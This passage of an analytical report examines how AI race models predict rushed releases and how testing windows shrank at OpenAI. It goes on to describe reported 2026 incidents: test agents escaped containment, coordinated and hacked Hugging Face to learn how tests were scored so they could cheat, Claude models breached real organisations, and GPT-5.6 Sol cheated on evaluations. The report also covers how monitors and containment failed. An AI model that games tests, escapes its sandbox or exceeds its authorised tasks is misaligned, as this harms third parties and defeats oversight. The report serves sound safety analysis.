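Faster detection mostly helps, but it can make an agreement harder to keep. If two firms plan to stop on the same day, each may be tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. The sooner that confirmation arrives, the less a firm loses by waiting for it. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can therefore cause an agreement to fail when it would have held under slower detection, although much faster detection makes stopping worthwhile again.

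AI companies can hide their progress by keeping a system internal. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this in a formal model where rivals see a new capability only after a delay before deployment. An outside evaluator who could confirm that a company had stopped would shorten that delay.

Researchers have used other models to look for agreements that countries would keep out of self-interest. In *The IAEA Solution*, the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) compares a race with a moratorium on superintelligence. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if it loses safely. If *W* is small, the country has little reason to accept the extra danger of racing.

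### A model of the release date

In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) models the release date directly. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Qi describes it as preliminary and incomplete.

Two firms each develop a model whose quality *q* rises with development time, while the harm from releasing it falls. The first to release takes a share *α* of the market, which is more than half, and the second gets the rest. If they release together, they split the market equally. A firm that releases at time *t* earns

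exp(−*rt*) × *v*(*q*(*t*)) × its market share,

where *v* is the model's value to customers and *r* is the rate at which the firm discounts later profits. Waiting improves the product but postpones the income, and it risks losing first place.

A firm with no rival would wait until the product's value was growing no faster than *r*. With a rival, each firm will release as soon as it would earn as much by going first as by going second at the best later time. This happens at the time *t*\* that satisfies

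*α* × exp(−*rt*\*) × *v*(*q*(*t*\*)) = (1 − *α*) × the highest later value of exp(−*rt*) × *v*(*q*(*t*)).

In Qi's example, a model released at time *t* has quality *q* = 1 − exp(−*t*), customers value it at its quality, and the harm is (1 − *q*)². The discount rate is 0.1, and the first firm to release takes 70% of the market. The first release comes at time 0.38, compared with 2.40 for a firm with no rival. The socially best time, which takes the harm into account, is 2.64. Quality is about 0.32 at the early release and 0.93 at the socially best time, and the early release causes roughly 90 times more harm.

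Competition accounts for nearly 90% of the difference between 0.38 and 2.64, since a firm with no rival would wait until 2.40 even if it cared nothing about the harm. Even a small advantage for the first firm would bring the release forward. The release would come at about 1.05 if that firm took 55% of the market, and at about 0.08 if it took 90%.

More competitors also bring the release forward. If the first of five firms still took 70% and the other four shared the rest, the release would move from 0.38 to about 0.08. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

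Qi's example depends on the assumption that better models are safer. This is reasonable for faults that more development removes, such as unreliable answers. It is less reasonable for dangerous abilities, which may grow with development, as the hazard does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In that case, more time would improve safety only if the firm spent it on safeguards.

The paper also claims that both firms release at 0.38, which doesn't fit its own payoffs. If both released then, each would earn about 0.15, but a firm that let its rival release first and waited until 2.40 would earn about 0.21. The payoffs therefore imply one early release and one much later release, so only the first model is rushed.

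Qi uses the same example to compare four policies. Social value here means customers' benefit minus the harm, with later releases discounted.

| Policy | Release time | Social value, according to Qi |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | −0.587 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 0.109 |
| Credible voluntary commitments | 2.40 | 0.702 |
| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 0.705 |
| Compulsory wait after the model is finished | 0.38 | −1.144 |

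The standard works best because firms can't gain by releasing early if regulators forbid release below a certain quality. The tax makes firms pay for the harm but doesn't remove the advantage of releasing first. Voluntary commitments do nearly as well as the standard, but only if others can see when a firm breaks its promise and can punish it. A standard also can't help until it exists, and Qi points to the European technical standards, which are late. Qi adds that a rule nobody can define precisely may end up only causing delay.

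Qi claims that a compulsory wait before release leads firms to release worse models. A firm must stop improving its model when it announces that the model is ready, and then wait for a time *Δ* before releasing it. According to Qi, firms announce earlier to make up for the wait, so they release a worse model on the same date.

The paper's equations don't support this. The wait multiplies a firm's payoff by the same factor, exp(−*rΔ*), for every announcement date, so the best date doesn't change. Firms should still announce at 0.38 and release the same model later. The −1.144 in the table is therefore not good evidence against waiting periods.

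The harm Qi describes could still occur if a firm had promised customers a fixed release date and had no slack in its schedule, because it would have to finish development earlier to leave time for the waiting period. Qi also says that waiting periods can help if firms are allowed to keep improving the model during them.

Qi calls Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge a "direct empirical confirmation" of the model. Anthropic did cite its rivals, which fits the model, but it also cited ambiguous test results and slow governments, which the model doesn't include.

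### When caution pays

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield accepted in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could lead companies to invest too little in safety, but they also described forces that push the other way. Customers may avoid a company with a reputation for unsafe products, courts may make it pay for damage its products cause, and regulators may penalise it. They argued that companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another and would lose little if another company broke an agreement.

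Another extension of the model in *Racing to the Precipice* adds liability. Suppose a winner that causes a disaster must also pay a penalty *L*. Rivals then have less reason to undercut the leader on safety, so the leader can be more careful. With *e* = 1, the leader's safety level becomes *g* + *L*/(1 + *L*), up to 1. If the gap *g* is 0.4 and the penalty is half the value of winning, safety rises from 0.4 to about 0.73, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 27%. At the same gap, a penalty of 1.5 times the value of winning would produce full safety.

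*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why a penalty can get a company to wait when fear of a catastrophe doesn't. The harm from a catastrophe is no reason to wait if the company would suffer equally whether it led or followed, and couldn't make a catastrophe less likely by waiting. A penalty that only the responsible company pays does give it a reason. Sharing the prize also helps, because it makes coming first worth less. However, liability is a weak deterrent if a company expects to go bankrupt before paying in full, or if the disaster would leave nobody to enforce the penalty.

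The models above also assume that safety work slows a company down. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model by Stafford and co-authors in which safety investment and research progress make each other more valuable. For example, a tool that shows engineers why a model misbehaves may also help them improve it.

How much safety a team chooses depends heavily on how much safety work slows it down. If full safety in *Racing to the Precipice* reduced a team's score by 0.5 instead of 1, the leader's safety level would be *g*/(0.5*e*). With a gap *g* of 0.4 and *e* = 1, that level would rise from 0.4 to 0.8. If safety work didn't slow teams at all, every team would choose full safety, however intense the race.

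A team that is behind may also choose to hold back. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between countries, the country that is behind does not use a risky technology before catching up if that country is not very capable or the two are only moderately hostile. A leader that assumes its rival will always take the risk may therefore cut its own safety work unnecessarily.

### From the models to a real schedule

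In these models, a race compresses safety work when five conditions hold. Precautions must take time, and coming first must be worth considerably more than coming second. A rival must be close, or the leader must believe it is. The company must also bear only part of the harm from a disaster, and it must be unable to rely on its rivals to slow down with it. If any condition is absent, the pressure may be much weaker or disappear. In Qi's model, for instance, the first release moves back to 2.40 as the first firm's share approaches half.

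The models can't be used to calculate how many weeks of testing a real company gives up. One way to apply *Racing to the Precipice* to a schedule is to divide a company's lead by the time full precautions would take, which gives the gap. If the lead is three months and full precautions take six, the gap is 0.5. With *e* = 1, the company chooses half the precautions, which take three months, exactly the length of its lead. With *e* = 0.5, it could take all six months, because its rival would not think overtaking worth the risk.

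That calculation needs three figures. Estimates of the lead vary with the models and dates compared. There is no standard measure of how long full precautions take, because developers are still working out what the precautions should be. Enmity is even harder to measure, because a company's statements about its rivals may not match what it would risk to beat them.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the pressure to race into impatience for profits, harm that falls on others, and the contest for the prize, and estimates the size of each during a period of rapid AI progress. It calibrates that period with a model, so the estimates do not measure what any company has done. Experiments can test whether players behave as the theory predicts. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with language models in a race game of this kind.

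## What happened to testing when release schedules shortened

In the formal models, a company with a close rival cuts the precautions that slow it down. Pre-release testing is a good place to look for this because developers and outside evaluators have published some of the dates. Most of the record concerns OpenAI, which has used outside testers since GPT-4, and some of its testers have complained to journalists.

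### Testing windows from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 Sol

Critics still use cases from 2023 and 2024 for comparison. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. One of them said that some dangerous capabilities emerged only after two months of testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. OpenAI reportedly sent out invitations to the launch party for GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024, before safety testing was finished.

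In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate its models. The newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI was about to release o3, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. Some testers had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, and one called the haste reckless.

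The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises two further complaints. OpenAI had promised to test for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, partly by fine-tuning its models. Fine-tuning is extra training on specialised examples, which can show what a model could do if someone adapted it for harm. OpenAI had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. It had also tested checkpoints instead of the finished models, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

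OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that no agreed standard required fine-tuning tests.

Dates from METR provide a partial check on the newspaper's sources. METR's work lasted 15 days, according to OpenAI's system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini (a system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and tests). This doesn't contradict the report of windows under a week, because different testers had different access. METR considered its window short, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

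The table gives the windows for OpenAI's models where a figure is available.

| Model | Release or report | Testing window | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About six months | Not specified |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR: one week | Earlier checkpoint |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR: 15 days; some others: less than a week | METR: earlier checkpoints |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR: four weeks | Checkpoints, from four weeks before release |
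| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR: two weeks | Early checkpoints, then the final one |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | METR gave no length | Final checkpoint |

METR's testing windows grew from one week to four between February and August 2025, then fell to two later that year. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that greater access to GPT-5 had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than before. OpenAI had also answered a list of questions about the model's training, and METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that those answers increased its evaluators' confidence in their results.

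The evidence for 2026 is mixed. Some evaluators told Axios in July that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). However, OpenAI called the testing before GPT-5.6's general release its "most extensive evaluation period yet". "Extensive" could refer to the number of tests or the number of days, and the evaluators who spoke to Axios may have been testing other companies' models.

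The median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases also shrank, by 71% between 2023 and early 2026, to 49 days, according to figures R&D World cited. Testing time seems to have fallen by more. METR's two-week windows are about 92% shorter than the six months for GPT-4, and even the four weeks for GPT-5 are 85% shorter. This comparison is rough, since the six months may cover GPT-4's whole testing period, while METR's figures cover one outside group's access.

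Competition doesn't always shorten testing. In February 2025, the same month METR had one week to test GPT-4.5, Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for almost a week despite pressure from rivals, because its staff had a specific worry about biological weapons. Testers have a weaker case for delay when they only suspect that another week would reveal a problem.

### What testers lose

Testers need time to draw out a model's full abilities, a process they call elicitation. They try different instructions, give the model more computing power, and adjust the scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. METR tested o3 only with simple scaffolds and expected that more elicitation would have raised its scores. If testers underestimate a model's abilities, its developer may conclude that it doesn't need certain safeguards.

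Elicitation can be limited for reasons other than a developer's launch date. In 2025, METR spent roughly one working day per model eliciting the abilities of several DeepSeek and Qwen models from China. It worked without the companies' involvement and had no launch to meet. Evaluators have to divide their time among many models, and a longer testing window doesn't give them more staff.

More elicitation also doesn't always change the result. METR let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model built for programming, use up to 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget METR had given a model. Tokens beyond the first five million helped only modestly. Two other scaffolds, including OpenAI's own, appeared to perform worse than METR's, although infrastructure problems prevented METR from running them on exactly the same tasks.

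A second loss is time with the version that the public will use. METR received only an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, a week before release. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a log of its access in November 2025:

- On 4 November, it received an early checkpoint.
- On 7 November, it received another.
- On 11 November, OpenAI told it that the second checkpoint was the final one.
- On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally run its tests again.
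- On 14 November, METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report to review.

METR published its evaluation on 19 November. Except for the tests it explicitly ran on early checkpoints, all of its results date from after the warning. It therefore had two days to produce new results for the preliminary report and at most seven before publication. Counting from first access to the last day would make the window for the main results look twice as long as it was.

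Even if checkpoints are nearly identical to final models, as OpenAI claims, test results from a checkpoint may not hold for the final model, because a small late change could affect the behaviour being tested. A developer that wants to use early results could agree beforehand on a short set of tests to repeat on the final version.

Safeguards also need testing, and fixing them takes time. OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, early access to o3 and an early version of its safeguards. A tester who receives a safeguard days before release may find a fault but never get to check whether the fix works.

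OpenAI allowed a longer review for gpt-oss, a pair of models with downloadable weights. It fine-tuned the models as an attacker might and asked outside assessors to review its methods. OpenAI says the process lasted several weeks and that it changed the fine-tuning in response to the assessors' recommendations. It also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. The Financial Times's sources had found this kind of test missing for newer models, but the gpt-oss review shows that OpenAI had not abandoned it altogether.

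OpenAI now fixes some faults after release. For GPT-5.6, it promised to run continuous automated attacks on its own safeguards during deployment, and said it would reproduce, fix and retest faults as people reported them. This is useful because millions of users will find faults that testers missed. It offers less protection against a fault that someone uses to cause serious harm before OpenAI learns of it.

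Evaluation reports can also come out after a model's release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a dated list of METR's evaluations. METR published its report on GPT-4o on 7 August 2024, 86 days after the model's launch. Its reports on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out 132 and 39 days after launch, respectively. Its reports on GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 came out on launch day, so METR published more promptly even though some testing windows stayed short.

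Developers' own documents can be late or incomplete too. On 24 April, eight days after o3's release, OpenAI added a section to the system card about evaluations of the model's written reasoning. A late section is still useful to researchers and customers, but outsiders can't use it to argue for delaying the release. Even a report published on launch day is too late for that, and OpenAI's contracts generally prevent testers from publishing confidential results earlier.

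### Whether automation makes up the time

METR's work gives some support to OpenAI's argument about automation. Models sometimes cheat in tests, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR used another AI model to search 385 attempts for cheating. It flagged 27, so METR's staff had to review only 7% of the attempts, and they confirmed cheating in 14. In earlier data, the same monitor had caught 95% of known cheating.

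Marking the 14 attempts as failures after the search reduced METR's estimate of the model's time horizon from about three hours 48 minutes to about two hours 45 minutes. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model can complete half the time. Automation let METR do this check quickly while people still judged the difficult cases.

By June 2026 the same problem had become much harder. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of its time horizon depended on what the evaluators did with such attempts:

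| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. To find out which figure was right, METR would have needed new tasks or different instructions rather than a faster cheating monitor. New tasks and instructions take time to prepare, and METR could not know beforehand whether the next version would cheat on those too.

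The amount of computing used is also a poor guide to how long testing took. OpenAI used over 700,000 chip-hours, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects. That would take about 29 days on a thousand A100s, or about three days on ten thousand. The figure is good evidence that the search was large, but not that testing lasted long or covered other kinds of risk.

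*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a 2026 commentary on one of Anthropic's models, argues that most of the testing consisted of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. Anthropic's system card covers many subjects, including sabotage, cheating and the model's awareness of being tested, and automation may make this breadth possible. But if the evaluating model has the same blind spots as the model being tested, running the tests more often won't reveal them.

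An invented example shows the difference between faster testing and thinner testing. Suppose testers have a 10% chance of finding a particular dangerous ability in each week of work, whatever happened in earlier weeks. After *n* weeks, the chance that they have found it is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

This comes to 19% after two weeks, 34% after four and 94% after 26. To match the 26-week result in two weeks, the testers would have to work 13 times as fast. If automation gave them that speed for half of these abilities and no speedup for the rest, their average chance of success in two weeks would be about 56%. They would run far more tests per week than the earlier testers but still miss more abilities. The half that automation didn't help with would probably include unfamiliar abilities for which nobody had yet written a test.

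### Evaluators' capacity in 2026

Evaluators told Axios in July 2026 that they were limited by access and money as well as time. Several groups often had to share one connection to a model, with a cap on the number of requests. They quickly reached the cap and could not run large tests before release, so a two-week window can allow much less than two weeks of testing.

Tests of the newest models have also become expensive. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, using serious software flaws that nobody had made public. He said EquiStamp would have to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for information about each flaw, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy it. Ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million, before the cost of running the test. An evaluator who could not afford this would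 gain little from an extra month for testing.

Models are also learning to recognise tests. According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical analysis of the testing of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Apollo Research could not produce meaningful results because the model was too aware that it was being evaluated. The analysis also criticises Anthropic for judging the model's autonomy mainly from a survey of 16 employees, because the formal tests no longer ruled out dangerous abilities. These problems would exist even on a generous schedule, although more time would help evaluators design tests that are harder to recognise.

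Evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for their access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". He attributed short testing windows and limited access to this dependence. It also affects what the public hears, because an evaluator unhappy with its testing window may prefer to complain anonymously or not at all. METR wrote that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on confidential information, though the company had not used its review to change them.

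METR's list of evaluations, a rough measure of its output, contains nine reports from 2025 (six of them in partnership with developers) but only two from 2026. METR also spent part of 2026 on longer exercises, including its work inside Anthropic, so reduced capacity alone does not explain the drop. These exercises may be a better use of its staff, but fewer models now get a public METR report of their own.

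Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argued that testing should move into training because a misaligned model could do harm before anyone considered releasing it. Models had just done this when they broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. The final testing window would also matter less if models were tested during training, as long as someone could stop training when a test went badly.

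### Two studies of competitive pressure

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, examined how competition affects ethics review at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company has formal ethical oversight but that oversight has little influence on decisions. This can happen through "temporal compression", in which faster development leaves reviewers less time for discussion and safety checks.

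The study uses public documents, including company policies, executives' statements, journalism and academic papers. Frimpong read these repeatedly and sorted the evidence under five headings: the company's ethics structures, their authority, competitive pressure, reviewers' ability to raise concerns, and the outcome. He accepted a pattern only when several independent sources supported it. He concluded that all four companies had visible ethics structures with limited power over strategic decisions, and that reviews often had less time as competition grew.

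This is evidence that similar complaints have arisen at several companies, but weak evidence that competition caused the problem. Frimpong chose companies that were under strong competitive pressure and already had documented disputes over ethics or governance, so his study cannot show how often companies under the same pressure avoid such disputes, or how often disputes arise without that pressure. His main Google example, the dismissal of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, predates the race that followed ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. He also found less visible evidence of conflict at Microsoft, yet counted the company as a case of governance under strain.

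Frimpong acknowledges that he coded the material alone, interviewed no one and saw no internal records. He did not measure how long any review took. The study therefore suggests a mechanism that researchers could test with dated internal documents, such as records of when reviewers received a product and when managers approved it.

The second study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked experts what they expected. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The 272 participants went through three rounds in late 2025 and covered 24 kinds of risk. Each rated the severity of risks in their own area of expertise from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

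"Competitive dynamics" tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest mean severity, 3.49. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments continued as they were, and about a 7% chance with practical, cost-effective safety measures. Catastrophes included events causing more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a purely economic disaster could count.

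These figures are opinions about the future, and Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies. The study also can't show that racing leads to unsafe releases, because the description the experts rated already said that competition increased the risk of releasing "unsafe and error-prone systems". The experts were judging how bad the results would be. The fall to 7% doesn't show which measures would work, because each expert imagined their own set.

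The Delphi study is still relevant to planning, because if experts consider competition as serious a risk as dangerous capabilities, a developer has reason to examine its schedule as closely as its models. The study does not cover how many days of testing to schedule.

### From shorter windows to worse decisions

The argument that shorter testing windows lead to worse release decisions requires that testers have less time, that they find less as a result, and that what they miss would have changed the decision. The evidence that testing time shrank is good for OpenAI between 2023 and early 2025, but less clear since. METR's statements about o3 support the claim that testers find less when they have less time. There is very little evidence that what testers missed would have changed a decision, because a developer rarely learns what another month of testing would have found.

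A short window also matters less when the model is far from a dangerous level. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR's most generous treatment of cheating and faulty tasks produced a time horizon of about five and a quarter hours. METR considered even a 20-hour time horizon too low for the catastrophic risks it was studying. Its estimate could have been far off without changing the conclusion, so two weeks were probably enough for that decision.

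GPT-5.6 Sol left much less room for error. Even with cheating counted as failure, METR's range was five to 40 hours. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it relied partly on the long-term trend and on test scores from OpenAI. The conclusion may well have been correct, but the usual measurement had failed for this model, and a developer would be unwise to schedule the same two weeks for testing the next, more capable one.

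Comparing models with long and short testing windows would not settle whether shorter windows lead to more problems. Developers may give more time to models that worry them, in which case longer windows would coincide with more problems. Popular models also attract more attackers and researchers after release, so people will find more faults in them however well the company tested them.

A developer could get better evidence by training a test model with several hidden weaknesses, such as a secret phrase that switches off its safeguards. It could then randomly assign teams to search for them for two weeks or eight, with or without automated tools. If the two-week teams with automated tools found as many weaknesses, and the same kinds, as the eight-week teams without the tools, OpenAI's argument would be much stronger.

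Ordinary evaluations could provide useful data too, if developers recorded the date of each serious finding. Suppose testers find 12 serious problems in four weeks. If they find seven in the first week, then three, one and one, another week would probably add little. If they find three every week, the rate hasn't dropped by the time testing ends. Developers would also have to record which planned tests they didn't run, which results came from the final version, and how many faults they fixed and retested before release.

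Developers already hold most of this information. They could publish the dates and counts without describing any dangerous ability, and add the number of serious faults found in the first 90 days after release. To show whether testing affected its decision, a company would also have to record what it had planned before the tests and whether the results changed that plan. The results might have changed the plan for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, if the extra week had confirmed its testers' fears.

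## The incidents of 2026 and the pauses that followed

Testing a dangerous model is safe only if the model cannot act outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their models had been acting outside their tests for weeks or months. Both companies then paused some of their work, and OpenAI had to pause again in September.

### How OpenAI's test environment failed

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems. The models ran as agents, using software tools and taking many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on a sealed environment to contain them. The agents were also supposed to work separately.

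Neither assumption held. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared internal service that supplied software and had its own internet connection. They used this service to get online and to leave messages for one another. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

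Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. In effect, the plan also assumed that an agent with an impossible task would fail harmlessly.

OpenAI had a second safeguard, automated monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. The company later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident and expanding its monitoring.

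There were several earlier warnings, which OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | Leaders handling the July alert were still unaware of the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network | On-call staff traced it to a test and advised that the test need not stop |
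| 5 July | An alert led staff to a serious break-in on the shared service | Staff rebuilt the service, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

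The agents got back onto the internet on 8 July, so this escape went unnoticed for 11 days. But a team had seen similar behaviour nearly eight weeks before the final alert. OpenAI's security tools had worked on 27 June and 5 July, which means that much of the failure was in how people responded. They repaired the service without recognising that the agents were cooperating and would look for another way out.

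### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. The models obtained data from one organisation's database, and one model published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems.

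An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open without either knowing. The earliest of the three breaches dated from April, and Anthropic found them on 23 and 24 July, so at least one went unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed either.

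In August, Anthropic found a fourth breach, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic says in a later assessment that the first review had missed some transcripts with internet access. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity.

Anthropic's plan was brittle. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When that configuration was wrong, nothing else stopped the models in time. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

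### Whether schedule pressure was a cause

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists schedule pressure as a cause of its incidents. OpenAI blames weak containment, missing monitors and poor escalation, along with models that had learned to cheat and rarely gave up. Anthropic first described its incidents as mainly operational failures. It later put more blame on the models, which had acted recklessly and tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real.

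METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, staffed the independent investigation at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and focused on events between 7 and 13 July. They did not list schedule pressure among their main findings, which concern the agents' behaviour. They could not have determined whether it contributed, because their remit excluded the earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs.

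Anthropic comes closest to naming speed as a cause. By spring 2026 it was creating reinforcement learning environments, the tasks a model practises on during training, "faster than our systems could vet them". A flawed environment can reward a model for cheating. Anthropic suspects that flaws it failed to remove contributed to the breaches.

To test this idea, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly. The experiment shows that flawed training can cause this kind of behaviour, but not how much the smaller share of flawed tasks in the public models' training affected them. Anthropic later looked for the origin of one model's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The rate of biased reasoning had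 not risen during training, which suggested that the environments did not directly encourage it.

Even if Anthropic's suspicion is correct, the problem was that it produced training tasks faster than it could review them, which is different from a deadline cutting a test short. The company had already slowed down in response. In April it stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month, flagged problems in more than 10% of them, and reinstated those only after staff had fixed them.

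The clearest admission of haste concerns the disclosure of the breaches. Anthropic wanted to report them quickly, so it relied on an AI-assisted search that missed some transcripts. For the same reason, its first analysis too readily accepted the models' stated beliefs. A more thorough review might have avoided these mistakes, but the affected organisations would have waited longer for a warning.

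Commentators have linked the breaches to speed more readily. In its report on OpenAI's August pause, Shepparton News noted that the company had significantly sped up its vetting of new models as competition intensified. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* interpreted OpenAI's statements to mean that its models' capabilities had advanced faster than its detection systems. Both may be right about the pace of development, but neither shows that a deadline caused the breach.

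The opposing view is that engineering decisions caused the breaches. OpenAI connected its test environment to a shared service that could reach the internet, and did not monitor the tests. Anthropic relied on a setting that nobody had properly checked. These mistakes could have caused breaches at any pace of development. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it had no launch date. Anthropic's breaches involved four models and the same kind of mistake over several months, which looks more like a persistent fault than a rush before one launch.

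This explanation fits the published evidence better, but it doesn't rule out schedule pressure, because engineers may choose a weaker design or put off adding monitors when they are short of time. The most obvious place to look for such pressure is OpenAI's decision to resume its tests on 7 July. Staff had found the break-in only two days earlier, and the company has not explained why it restarted so soon. It says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response. Messages from those two days could show whether anyone argued for a longer stop and what it would have delayed.

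### What each company paused

The table sets out the main pauses and the cancelled release.

| Work affected | Trigger | Scope | Length | Condition for resuming | Known by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training, summer | Hugging Face breach; signs that its Astra model might be dangerous in cybersecurity | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks; start date not disclosed | Secure the research environment and extend monitoring | Training resumed in August |
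| OpenAI's largest planned run | Same | One large reinforcement learning run | Held until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place | Restarted; some smaller runs were still on hold on 1 September |
| Anthropic's cyber tests | Breaches during tests | Internal and external tests of unreleased models | From 23 July; internal pause brief | New monitoring and isolation; outside testers accept new rules | Resumed by 31 August |
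| Anthropic's training | Same | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | New automated monitor; manual review for some environments | Most had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI's training, September | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Until 1 October | Additional safeguards; no internet access for frontier training | Resumed |
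| GPT-6.1 Astra | Model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests | Public release planned for October | Open-ended | None reported | Reported as shelved on 28 September |

OpenAI said it had more than one reason for its summer pause. The company said its new safeguards were not a direct response to the Hugging Face breach alone (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). According to eWeek, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told TIME that the most capable models had shown "various degrees of misalignment" and were advancing faster than expected.

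The two-week figure leaves out some of the disruption. Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. Staff then decided, for each type of work, when it could safely resume. In August, Mia Glaese, who leads safety and alignment at OpenAI, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast.

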